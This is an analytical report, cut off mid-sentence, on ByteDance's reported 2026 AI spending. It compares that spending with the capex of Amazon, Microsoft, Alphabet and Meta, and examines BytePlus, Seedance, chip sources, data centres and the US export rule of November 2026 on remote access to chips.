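No report up to early December 2026 gives an approved budget above 200 billion yuan or a total for ByteDance's spending in 2026. On 19 August, 鞭牛士 still described the company as considering $70 billion, and on 3 September, two-thirds of the way through the year, 鞭牛士 and 龙 used similar words. The repetition may mean that ByteDance had not decided, or that journalists were reusing the background paragraph from May.

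The wording had changed slightly by November. IT之家 described an investment of up to $70 billion as part of ByteDance's core plan to regain its lead in AI, but did not say when ByteDance would spend the money or whether managers had approved it. The yuan had continued to rise, so $70 billion was worth 468 billion yuan. The article also cited an August report in the Financial Times that ByteDance was training a model with perhaps 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns from data. Training a model that size takes a great deal of computing power, which is consistent with a larger budget but does not show how large.

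ByteDance's profit for the first half of the year is the closest evidence of its actual spending. The Information reported that it fell by a single-digit percentage, to $20 billion, as the company increased its investment in AI. But profit is a poor guide to capital spending in the same period because the company spreads the cost of equipment over several years. If ByteDance had spent $35 billion from January to June, in equal monthly amounts and on equipment with a five-year life, depreciation would have reduced profit by only about $1.75 billion. Higher wages, marketing or rent could easily have reduced profit by as much, so the fall is compatible with either of May's budgets.

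ByteDance has said little about the figures. It did not respond to the Financial Times in December 2025, and a spokesperson did not comment for Bloomberg's August report. Its only known on-the-record response to a leaked budget came in January 2025, when it denied the Reuters report without elaborating, according to The Edge Malaysia.

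## What it would take to compete with Amazon and Microsoft abroad

Even if ByteDance spent the full $70 billion in 2026, that would be less than Amazon spent between July and September. ByteDance could also compete by selling cloud services to the businesses that now buy from Amazon and Microsoft, or by offering AI products that people abroad prefer to American ones. It is far behind on spending and probably further behind in cloud services, so its best chance is in products, especially AI video.

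### Spending as much

In May, the four big US hyperscalers planned to spend up to $725 billion in 2026, or about $181 billion each on average. Their forecasts have changed little since then. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total of their October guidance at $720 to $740 billion, or $180 to $185 billion each. In January the total was just over $640 billion.

Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts to expect about $170 billion for the calendar year (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). That is $5 billion less than Microsoft forecast in July, because other companies were late delivering data centre capacity to it.

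The table compares these forecasts with ByteDance's ceiling. Alphabet's quarterly figures come from *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026), Meta's from *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026), and Amazon's from 华尔街见闻. The last column divides each forecast, or its midpoint if it is a range, by four times the company's latest quarterly revenue. For ByteDance, it divides the ceiling by twice the reported revenue for the first half of the year.

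| | Capex in 2026 | Multiple of $70 billion | Capex, July to September | Capex as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 3.1 | $75.9 billion | 27% |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | 2.9 | $51.4 billion | 39% |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | 2.4 | $45.2 billion | 46% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 2.0 | $34.9 billion | 54% |
| ByteDance | up to $70 billion | 1 | unknown | up to 29% |

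Fitzgerald puts the four companies' spending in the third quarter at over $210 billion, or over $70 billion a month. ByteDance's spending ceiling for the whole year would have covered one month of that.

Whether ByteDance is catching up with Amazon in spending depends on which leaked figure for 2026 is right. Amazon spent about five times as much as ByteDance in 2025. If ByteDance spends $70 billion in 2026, that multiple will fall to about three. If it spends only the roughly $29 billion that Feng's sources described in early May, the multiple will rise to more than seven.

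Under the plans for 2027, the gap between Alphabet's and ByteDance's spending would grow from $130 billion to $200 billion. ByteDance has discussed spending $100 billion that year, while Alphabet expects to spend $300 billion, Gerut reports. Alphabet would still be spending about three times as much. Amazon also told investors to expect a significant increase.

Meta is the American company most like ByteDance, since both earn most of their money from advertising on social media. Their revenues are also similar, at about $258 billion a year for Meta and $240 billion for ByteDance. Gerut cites a forecast that Meta's capex will almost double in 2026, to about $140 billion, which is twice ByteDance's ceiling of $70 billion. That ceiling is close to what Meta spent in 2025. ByteDance could therefore spend the full $70 billion without using a larger share of its revenue than Meta, though Meta's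 investors are already uneasy about its spending.

These figures are not quite comparable. Amazon's $220 billion includes robots and satellites, although most of it goes to Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. Microsoft's forecast fell when outside suppliers delivered capacity late, which suggests that it counts some leased data centres as capex. ByteDance reportedly treats its foreign leases as running costs, so the table probably understates its spending somewhat. But to match Microsoft, ByteDance would need $100 billion a year of computing outside its capex, and no report suggests that it rents nearly that much.

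The American companies could also run short of money or become unwilling to keep spending. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash from its operations minus what it spends on capital assets, was minus $42.4 billion over the 12 months to September. Alphabet's and Meta's were negative in the third quarter. Investors are worried, and a cut in US spending would help ByteDance catch up. However, Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June, more than ByteDance's spending ceiling, and ByteDance has no public shareholders to raise money from.

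### Would cheaper data centres make up the difference?

According to analysts cited by Simonetta, ByteDance could build the same computing capacity as its US competitors for less money because data centres cost less in China. There is good evidence for the lower cost. Everlyn and colleagues write that Western builders cannot match the speed or unit costs of construction in inland China, where developers face few power shortages or protests.

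But buildings are only part of the bill. Suppose that a US company spends a share *s* of its budget on chips and other equipment, and the rest on buildings, power supply and cooling. A Chinese company pays the same prices for equipment but only a fraction *p* of the US price for everything else. Capacity that costs the US company $1 then costs the Chinese company

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*

dollars. Dividing $70 billion by this amount gives the US budget that would buy the same capacity. If equipment is half of the US budget and Chinese construction costs half as much, the result is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and $70 billion is worth about $93 billion. If Chinese buildings were free, *p* would be zero and $70 billion would be worth $140 billion.

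| Equipment as a share of the US budget | Worth of $70 billion if buildings cost half as much | Worth of $70 billion if buildings are free |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $93 billion | $140 billion |
| 75% | $80 billion | $93 billion |

The lower row is more realistic. Hood said that about three quarters of Microsoft's capex in the latest quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to Yicai's *微软最新财报出炉* (2026). ByteDance's December plan set aside 53% of its budget for AI processors alone, and servers also need memory, storage and networking equipment. Even the most generous result in the table, $140 billion, is below Microsoft's $170 billion and far below Amazon's $220 billion. Even if its buildings were free, ByteDance would match Microsoft only if equipment made up no more than 41% of a US budget.

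ByteDance mostly rents its data centre space in China, so cheap construction lowers its rent but has little effect on its capex. If all of the $70 billion went on equipment, it would buy as much equipment as a US company with Microsoft's mix of spending would get from a $93 billion budget. That makes $93 billion a fairer figure than $70 billion to compare with the American budgets, although ByteDance would pay for the buildings separately, as rent.

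The calculation also assumes both companies get equally good chips for their money. ByteDance cannot freely buy the best American chips for use in China, and if the ones it can get do less work per dollar, the $93 billion figure is too high.

ByteDance's construction savings apply only to data centres in China. Businesses often want their data kept in their own region, and nearby servers respond faster, so ByteDance needs data centres abroad too. In Finland or Thailand, it has to pay local prices for land, labour and electricity, as Amazon and Microsoft would. Cheap construction in China helps it serve Doubao's users at home and could free some money for projects abroad, but it gives ByteDance no direct cost advantage over an American company building in the same foreign city.

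### Selling cloud services to the same customers

BytePlus sells foreign companies much of what Volcano Engine sells in China. ByteDance launched it in 2021 to market the technology behind its own apps, such as software that recommends products or videos. It now also sells computing and access to ByteDance's AI models, and charges customers by how much they use. An online shop might use BytePlus to choose what each visitor sees, or a software developer to add video generation to an app.

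ByteDance does not publish BytePlus's revenue, but its total revenue from abroad sets an upper limit. ByteDance reported revenue of $120 billion in the first half of 2026, and just over 30% of it came from outside China. That is roughly $36 billion, or $18 billion a quarter, across all its businesses there. The American companies' figures below cover July to September.

| Business | Quarterly revenue | Growth in a year |
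|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Microsoft's Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | more than 100% |
| All of ByteDance's foreign business | about $18 billion | unknown |
| BytePlus | unpublished | unknown |

The AWS figure comes from Amazon (2026), and the figure for Azure, the part of Microsoft that rents out computing, comes from Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* gives a larger figure, $63.9 billion for "Microsoft Cloud", but that includes subscriptions to office software, so Azure is the better comparison for BytePlus.

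ByteDance's total foreign revenue is less than half of AWS's revenue, and most of it comes from TikTok rather than BytePlus. If BytePlus accounted for a hypothetical 5% of that foreign revenue, it would earn about $0.9 billion a quarter, or 2% of what AWS earns.

The leaders are also growing quickly. AWS took in about $13 billion more in the third quarter than a year earlier, and Azure about $11 billion more. A cloud business one tenth the size of AWS would need about $18 billion in annual revenue today. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If he is right, that same business would need about $36 billion a year by the end of 2028 to remain one tenth the size of AWS.

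Much of the future demand is already under contract. AWS has $578 billion of unfulfilled orders, according to 华尔街见闻. Microsoft has $677 billion, though that figure covers all its business customers, including those who buy software. Some of these commitments last for many years. The AI company Anthropic, for example, has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity, Herrera reports.

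Amazon's list of new AWS agreements includes NATO, the telecoms company Verizon and OpenAI. ByteDance has little prospect of winning some of these customers at any price. NATO, as a military alliance of Western states, will not trust a Beijing company with its data, and American AI labs would be handing their most valuable models to a competitor if they used ByteDance's cloud.

ByteDance is a customer of the companies it hopes to challenge. The $500 million contract for Microsoft servers that Bangura described in November would be worth only about 1.5% of one quarter's Azure revenue, but it would make ByteDance's services abroad partly dependent on Microsoft. Renting from a rival is a quick way to get computing power, but it makes undercutting that rival difficult because the rent includes the rival's profit.

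But the American companies cannot serve everyone who wants to buy. Hood said demand for Microsoft's services still exceeds supply, and Jassy told investors that customers were "gobbling" up new capacity almost as fast as AWS installed it. Customers who cannot get enough capacity may consider a supplier they would otherwise ignore. ByteDance can benefit only if it has capacity left after running TikTok and its own AI products.

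### AI products that people abroad choose

ByteDance has already persuaded people around the world to use its products. 凤凰网 reports that TikTok Shop, the shopping service inside TikTok, had 400 million active customers in 2025 and sold them nearly $100 billion worth of goods. The research firm EchoTik estimated that TikTok Shop was selling almost as much as eBay by the third quarter of that year.

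ByteDance's success abroad is in entertainment and shopping. AI helps choose the videos and products, but people do not come to TikTok to buy AI, so ByteDance's foreign revenue is not evidence that it can sell chatbots or computing. This success does let ByteDance put new AI tools in front of a very large audience. According to Asia Tech Review, it is already using AI in TikTok, CapCut and Lark.

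Seedance is the strongest of ByteDance's AI products abroad. Even 凤凰网, which is more cautious about Seedance than Everlyn and colleagues, places it among the world's mainstream video models, so ByteDance is competing at or near the front. ByteDance also owns apps for editing and posting short videos, so someone can generate a clip with Seedance, cut it in CapCut and publish it on TikTok. Merchants on TikTok Shop are a natural market, since they need a constant supply of short product videos and many cannot afford a film crew.

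This resembles the way ByteDance used Douyin to promote Doubao in China. Doubao's rise suggests that promotion through a popular app works when the product is also good, as ByteDance's video models are. A lead in one kind of model can disappear with a competitor's next release, but TikTok's audience would be much harder to copy.

Lark faces a harder market because it competes with Microsoft 365, which many companies already use for email, documents and meetings. Switching means moving years of files and retraining staff. Microsoft can also sell these customers AI as an add-on. Its assistant, Copilot, had 30 million paid seats by the end of June, up from 20 million three months earlier, Herrera reports.

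ByteDance has no chatbot abroad with a position like Doubao's in China. Doubao succeeded without the best text model, but it faced little competition from ChatGPT and other American chatbots, which are not widely available in China. Dola, ByteDance's app for other countries, formerly called Cici, has to compete with them. Zhang Yiming reportedly believes ByteDance is still years behind OpenAI and Anthropic. If he is right, an early breakthrough abroad is less likely, at least for demanding work such as programming.

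### Trust, security and copyright

The US government forced ByteDance to restructure TikTok on security grounds, although TikTok mostly holds data about what people watch and post. A cloud provider holds its customers' own records, from payrolls to product designs, so a government that distrusts ByteDance with videos has more reason to distrust it with those records. The risk of restrictions also deters companies that have no security worries of their own, because moving their software off BytePlus could be expensive if their government later restricts the service.

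Some Chinese AI models can still sell abroad. In the third quarter, Amazon added two of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3, to Bedrock, the service through which AWS customers use AI models. Both developers let others download their models, so Amazon can run them on its own servers, and customers' data never reaches the Chinese developers.

The main obstacle for ByteDance is therefore who runs the servers. It keeps its best Doubao models and Seedance closed, so customers normally have to send data to ByteDance or a partner it has approved. It could release more of its models, as it did with Seed-OSS-36B, but then Amazon and others could sell access to them and keep most of the money. It could also license its closed models to a local company that runs them in its own data centres, as it licensed TikTok's algorithm in the US. Either course would spread ByteDance's technology abroad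 without making BytePlus a competitor to AWS.

Jassy expects six to eight comparable leading models to exist in two or three years, with most companies using several of them. This would make it easier for ByteDance to sell its model to companies that also use American ones. It would also strengthen companies that offer many models in one service, such as Amazon.

Seedance has a separate legal problem. In February 2026, soon after ByteDance released version 2.0, Disney sent the company a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of using Disney's characters without permission. ByteDance promised stronger safeguards. It can block requests for famous characters, but clips of them helped make Seedance popular, and blocking those requests does not settle whether ByteDance was entitled to train on the films.

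Copyright could hurt sales even if no court rules against ByteDance. Film studios and large advertisers are among the customers with the most to spend on generated video, but they are cautious about using clips that might infringe someone's rights. A small merchant selling phone cases on TikTok has less to fear. So the dispute may push Seedance towards a market of many small customers, which suits ByteDance's apps better than BytePlus.

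### Low prices and less contested markets

ByteDance usually competes with stronger rivals by charging less. A foreign developer with millions of routine requests, such as sorting messages or translating product pages, may care more about price than about having the best model.

Low prices bring in little revenue, though. To earn a tenth of what AWS earns, about $18 billion a year, ByteDance would have to sell about 136 trillion tokens a day at the 37 cents per million that it charged in China for its basic model in late 2025. That is more than its models were processing in March for all users, paying or not. ByteDance would therefore have to rely on video and more advanced models, which sell at higher prices.

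Amazon also has plenty of room to lower its prices in response. AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46 billion, a margin of 39%. It could cut all its prices by a third and still make a small profit if its costs and sales volume stayed the same. It is also lowering its own costs. Amazon says customers who used its in-house chips saved over $2 billion in the third quarter. Because demand exceeds supply, the American companies have little reason to cut prices now. This gives ByteDance an opening, though it may not last if the shortage ends.

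Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Latin America offer better prospects than the US. TikTok is already popular in many of these countries, and their governments are generally less hostile to Chinese technology. Their markets are also smaller. Everlyn and colleagues expect Latin America to have about 2 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2026, against 56 gigawatts in the US. A company could therefore become an important supplier there with far less money than in Virginia or Texas. The budget gap also matters less there because Amazon and Microsoft must spread their spending over many more customers and countries.

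ByteDance's biggest known commitment in these regions is its $25 billion project in Thailand. Asia Tech Review says the money is for TikTok, so it is unclear how much of the computing power BytePlus will be able to sell. Data centres built for TikTok could still help BytePlus, since ByteDance would already have staff, suppliers and electricity contracts in the country.

Success there would make ByteDance a regional competitor, a much more modest ambition than matching the American companies worldwide. The same customers can buy from AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Alibaba, which also sells cloud services in Southeast Asia. BytePlus would probably do best with companies that already advertise or sell on TikTok, want video tools and are sensitive to price. ByteDance could win many of them with a much smaller budget than Amazon's if it can put enough chips in data centres outside China.

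## How the money becomes computing power: chips, data centres and export rules through 2026

AI processors take the largest known share of ByteDance's budget and are the hardest item to buy. Buildings and electricity are easier to get in China. Abroad, ByteDance could use better chips until November 2026, when a new US rule put much of that supply in doubt.

### Where each yuan goes

The December 2025 plan allotted 53% of its spending to AI processors. No report breaks down the other 47%, which has to cover the rest of each server, the network that connects the servers, and anything ByteDance builds for itself. It is also unclear whether the larger budgets of May kept the same split.

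Higher memory prices raise the cost of both parts. High-bandwidth memory comes attached to the AI processor, so the 53 fen includes its price, while the server's ordinary memory is bought separately.

Buildings take up only a small part of ByteDance's capital budget because the company rents most of its space. Electricity is a running cost and falls outside that budget, but the bill can still be large. ByteDance occupies roughly 4.8 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China, based on estimates by Everlyn and colleagues. Running all of it at full load for a year would use 42 terawatt-hours, which would cost about 17 billion yuan at an assumed price of 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The real bill is probably lower because data centres rarely run at full load.

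### Nvidia chips

US rules have kept Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China since 2022. ByteDance could still buy the weaker models that Washington allowed into the country, or use the better ones in data centres abroad.

The planned trial order of 20,000 H200s, which can both train and run models, belonged to the first route. Washington had approved the chip's export, but Beijing had not cleared imports by May 2026. No report up to early December shows that Beijing has cleared them since or that ByteDance has received the chips.

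The foreign route has probably supplied much more. The Russian technology site ServerNews, in *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026), links to an earlier report that ByteDance would gain access to $2.5 billion worth of B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. That is about six times the value of the H200 trial. According to a Financial Times report cited by 황 (2026) in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*, ByteDance and Alibaba were already training models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia in November 2025.

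By December 2026, ByteDance was moving part of its 2027 budget for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, two people told Reuters, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). ByteDance had not decided how much to move because it did not yet know how strictly Washington would enforce the November rule.

### Chinese chips

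ByteDance has bought chips from Huawei and Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, for years and plans to keep buying from both in 2027. They are probably its most important suppliers inside China, but no report gives the size of its orders or the split of chips between training and inference.

Only one Chinese chip order has a reported size, and it is with a smaller company. In June, *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker* (Charlene Chen, 2026) described a reported plan to buy at least 50,000 inference chips from Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai designer. ServerNews also links to a report of talks to buy chips from Baidu, which competes with ByteDance in chatbots. ByteDance is presumably considering a rival's chips because it cannot get enough elsewhere.

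Money alone will not fix this quickly. Reuters' sources said Chinese factories cannot keep up with demand, and SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, has faced limits on expanding its output. ByteDance also competes with Tencent for the same supply, since Huawei was Tencent's largest domestic supplier in 2026. If all the big internet companies raise their budgets for Chinese chips at once, some of the extra money will push up prices or go unspent until chips are available.

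### ByteDance's own designs

ByteDance has designed a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor that every server needs alongside its AI chips. CPUs matter more now that people use AI agents, because an agent spends much of its time running programs and moving data between calls to the model. ByteDance had been using an early version internally since late 2025, according to *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026). The company aimed to finish the next design by early 2027 and mass-produce it in the second half of that year, so the new chip cannot add to its computing power in 2026.

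ByteDance also designs AI chips and plans to spend more on them in 2027. It has never publicly disclosed its progress in chip design, so the number of chips it has made is unknown.

ByteDance owns no factory to make these chips, so it must find a manufacturer, and TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, has become much harder for Chinese designers to use. After the November rule, TSMC decided to halt some orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a US licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Smaller numbers mean newer processes, which fit more circuits on a chip. Chinese designers will mostly have to use 28 or 40 nanometres, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging (the techniques that join a processor closely to its memory), and an AI chip made that way would be far weaker than one from Nvidia.

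If SMIC cannot make up the difference, ByteDance will be able to use a larger budget for its own chips to pay engineers well before it can get many chips made.

### Qualcomm and MediaTek

ByteDance can also get chips from foreign companies that design them to a customer's needs. Such a chip, called an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), is less flexible but does one kind of work cheaply.

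Earlier in 2026 ByteDance agreed to buy millions of AI chips from Qualcomm, the American company best known for its phone processors, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in DoNews' *消息称字节跳动洽谈采购联发科 AI 芯片用于数据中心* (2026). US rules at the time allowed such deals if the computing power stayed below a set threshold. The reports do not include the chips' purpose, but inference is much more likely than training, because training a large model requires very powerful chips working closely together, which the threshold excludes.

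In June, Reuters' sources described a less settled arrangement, in which Qualcomm was in talks to provide design services to ByteDance but the companies had signed nothing (Constantin, 2026, *Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance*). One source said the talks covered video processing units, with mass production planned by the end of the year. Bloomberg and Reuters may have been describing two different contracts, one to buy chips and one for help in designing them. Qualcomm was also helping with ByteDance's CPU, partly to secure space at a foundry, so the companies had more than one project together.

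Qualcomm's own forecasts suggest that an order for "millions" of its chips is less enormous than it sounds beside one for 20,000 H200s. The company is aiming for $5 billion of data centre revenue in its 2027 financial year, which ends in September, according to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026). If all of this came from ByteDance and paid for two million chips, each would cost $2,500, an eighth of the price of an H200. So either the chips are much smaller than Nvidia's, or Qualcomm will deliver them over several years. Qualcomm had begun shipping AI processors by December, according to Prior's *Qualcomm (NASDAQ* (2026), but no report identifies ByteDance as the buyer.

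In October ByteDance was in advanced talks to buy custom AI chips for data centres from MediaTek, a Taiwanese designer of phone chips. The deal could make ByteDance the second-largest customer of MediaTek's custom-chip (ASIC) business, after Google, according to TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (2026). MediaTek expected only about $2 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, so the deal could not have accounted for much of ByteDance's budget that year.

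The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Source of chips | Reported quantity | Use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200s for China | 20,000 (trial) | Training or inference | No sign of Beijing's approval or of delivery |
| Nvidia chips abroad | $2.5 billion of B200s in one report; total unknown | Training, probably also inference | In use, but large sites now need US licences |
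| Huawei and Cambricon | Unpublished | Not reported | Buying continues |
| Iluvatar CoreX | At least 50,000 | Inference | Plan reported in June, no confirmed delivery |
| ByteDance's own CPU | Unpublished | Supports both | Early version in use, next one due in late 2027 |
| ByteDance's own AI chips | Unpublished | Not reported | More spending planned for 2027, manufacturing uncertain |
| Qualcomm | Millions | Probably inference | Agreement reported, deliveries unconfirmed |
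| MediaTek | Undecided | Not reported | Advanced talks in October |

### Data centres in China

China has over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity and the United States has 56, according to a count Everlyn and colleagues published in September 2026. ByteDance's share, a fifth of the Chinese total, equals about 9% of American capacity.

Published estimates of China's total capacity differ by a factor of 15. To get a firmer figure, the research firm SemiAnalysis, where Everlyn and colleagues work, tracks construction at more than 1,000 facilities belonging to over 60 operators and estimates how much capacity each will deliver every quarter up to 2032. Its total of 24 gigawatts excludes about 20 gigawatts of projects that have a delivery date and another 30 that operators have only announced. Including these would triple the total, which may explain part of the disagreement between other estimates.

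SemiAnalysis works out ByteDance's share by identifying the tenants of each building and tracking when they sign leases and when landlords hand over the space. It cannot check the result against ByteDance's accounts. Data from listed landlords would also be insufficient, because GDS and VNET, the only two with shares traded in the US, won barely a third of ByteDance's and Alibaba's orders between 2024 and September 2026. For some large operators, SemiAnalysis divides the capacity according to the operator's mix of customers, so "a fifth" is a careful estimate.

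A gigawatt also measures electricity, not computing. With the same amount of power, a data centre with newer chips can do much more computing. Since ByteDance cannot freely bring the best processors into China, its 4.8 gigawatts probably provide less computing than the same capacity would in Virginia.

China's data centres have plenty of empty space but too little that suits AI. Operators first built for many small customers, and much of that space does not work for a company that wants to fill a whole campus with AI servers. But Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt facility in less than a year.

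ByteDance seems to be planning for far more capacity. According to ServerNews, Chinese media reported in September that the company was in talks with data centre operators about another 5 to 6 gigawatts in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia. That would more than double its capacity in China and require 50 to 60 buildings of 100 megawatts each. ServerNews also mentions an unconfirmed 500-megawatt agreement with VNET and a site that ByteDance is building in Datong, in Shanxi province.

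Landlords would probably build most of the data centres in Ulanqab with borrowed money and repay it from the rent, so ByteDance's capex would cover little more than the servers. The arrangement also commits ByteDance to years of rent, and the landlords would struggle to repay their loans if it left.

### Data centres abroad

ByteDance's foreign sites serve TikTok as well as its AI work, and reports rarely say how much of each site does which.

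- In Malaysia, it is the anchor tenant of a Bridge Data Centres site in Johor, the state next to Singapore. An anchor tenant is the main customer around which a landlord plans a project.
- In Singapore, it works with the data centre company DayOne, which is also expanding in Johor.
- In Thailand, it has the $25 billion project for TikTok.
- In Finland, it works with DayOne and Hyperco, and in Norway it rents from Green Mountain.
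- In the US, Oracle houses TikTok's servers in Texas.

ServerNews also lists planned projects in Brazil and Australia.

Some of these landlords depend heavily on a single tenant. DayOne got 69% of its revenue from one customer in the first half of 2026, and Reuters believes that customer is ByteDance, according to 황. In October DayOne obtained about $3.7 billion of further financing for Johor, a month before the US announced its rule.

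Everlyn and colleagues expected the overseas capacity leased by Chinese hyperscalers to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. That implies about 2 gigawatts in 2026 for all of them together, so ByteDance leases much less abroad than in China. ServerNews mistakenly gives the forecast of 4 gigawatts as the current total. The forecast predates the rule and excludes hundreds of thousands of AI chips that Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers.

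### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the rule, though the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. According to the announcement by BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip exports. BIS released the text in mid-November, and it took effect on 19 November.

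The legal details here come mainly from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary. Three of the rule's provisions affect ByteDance:

1. **Remote access.** A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China.
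2. **Five countries.** Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Deliveries to companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.
3. **Manufacturing.** Foundries face stricter checks before they can make advanced chips for certain designers, depending on where the designer or its parent is based.

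The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it works on. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. If each chip and its supporting equipment draw 1.5 kilowatts, 760 chips would need a little over one megawatt. ByteDance's planned trial order for China would have been 26 times the threshold.

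Splitting the chips among small sites would not avoid the rule if the sites work together, because the rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres. The rule also applies if a site that served other customers starts serving Chinese ones.

Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions", which threatens their supply of new chips but does not directly order them to switch off the old ones. BIS is taking comments until 19 January and could still change the rule.

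Recommendation systems for social media and online shops are exempt from the licence requirement, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). TikTok can therefore probably keep using advanced chips to choose videos and products.

### What the rule means for ByteDance

The exemption protects the businesses that bring in most of ByteDance's foreign revenue. It does not appear to cover training a model, generating video with Seedance or renting out computing power through BytePlus, which ByteDance would need to do to challenge American companies abroad.

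Malaysia and Thailand are the most exposed because both the remote access provision and the five-country provision apply there. Finland and Norway are not among the five countries, though Norway was on an earlier draft list reported by The Information. A large AI site for ByteDance would still need a licence in either place. The exemption for American companies is part of the five-country provision, so it might not cover the Microsoft servers that ByteDance was close to renting in November.

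Nvidia reportedly responded at once by blocking shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). On 24 November the US also put Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, on its trade blacklist.

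Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, says in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) that new projects relying on Chinese customers could also struggle to find funding. An anonymous former manager of a Malaysian project guessed that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He gave the plausible reason that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity before they needed it, half of it for Chinese clients.

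The heads of Tencent and Alibaba said in November that the rule would affect their plans, and Alibaba may lower its long-term data-centre target. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expected training to take longer. But his colleague James Mitchell saw no effect on Tencent's cloud business, which mostly runs inference and needs only a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips, according to *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026).

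This is less reassuring for ByteDance than for Tencent. Lau was talking particularly about small, efficient models, while much of ByteDance's load comes from video, which needs far more computation per request. ByteDance could probably still run its inference on Chinese chips, but it would need a great many of them, and any chip serving Doubao's users is unavailable for training.

The clearest warning about training comes from Moonshot AI, a startup that said losing access to computing abroad could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year, AsiaOne reports. ByteDance has far more hardware in China than Moonshot, so its delay should be shorter. But it was reportedly training a model with perhaps 10 trillion parameters, and Nvidia's best chips are hardest to replace for that kind of work. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company's own chips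 can already train very large models, though he has an incentive to sound optimistic because Alibaba plans to list its chip unit on the stock market.

### Higher prices or more computers?

Some of the growth in ByteDance's budget only offsets higher prices. One of Feng's sources named memory prices as a reason for the increase to over 200 billion yuan. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that Alibaba attributed its own higher spending to expansion, extra CPUs for agents and the rising price of chip components. There is no public figure for how much of either company's increase came from higher prices, but the effect of different price rises can be calculated.

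If memory made up a share *m* of the December plan and its price then rose to *k* times the old level, the same equipment would now cost 1 + *m*(*k* − 1) times as much. Dividing a later budget by that factor gives its equivalent at December's prices. The table does this for Feng's minimum and for Bloomberg's $70 billion (476 billion yuan), using invented memory shares and price rises.

| Memory's share of the December plan | Change in its price | Worth of 200 billion yuan | Worth of 476 billion yuan |
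|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Doubles | 182 billion | 433 billion |
| 20% | Doubles | 167 billion | 397 billion |
| 20% | Triples | 143 billion | 340 billion |

The December plan was for 160 billion yuan. The budget of early May was 25% larger, but it would buy only 4% more equipment in the middle row and less equipment than the December plan in the last row. Higher prices could therefore explain most or even all of the first increase.

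They cannot explain the second. Even if memory tripled in price, $70 billion would still buy more than twice as much equipment as the December plan. In the middle row, prices account for about a quarter of the 316 billion yuan increase.

The table also assumes that the equipment stays the same. If ByteDance's Chinese chips do less work per yuan than the ones they replace, its computing power will grow more slowly than the table suggests.

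### Could ByteDance spend $70 billion in a year?

Limits on space and electricity would not have stopped ByteDance. If it divided the $70 billion in the same proportions as in December, $37 billion would go on AI processors, enough for 1.9 million chips at the price of an H200. At 1.5 kilowatts each, they would need about 2.8 gigawatts. That is a lot for one tenant to add in a year, but China has 20 gigawatts of projects with scheduled dates on the way, and ByteDance could put some of the chips abroad or use them to replace older ones.

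Finding $37 billion worth of processors is much harder. The known orders come to less than a quarter of that, even on very generous assumptions:

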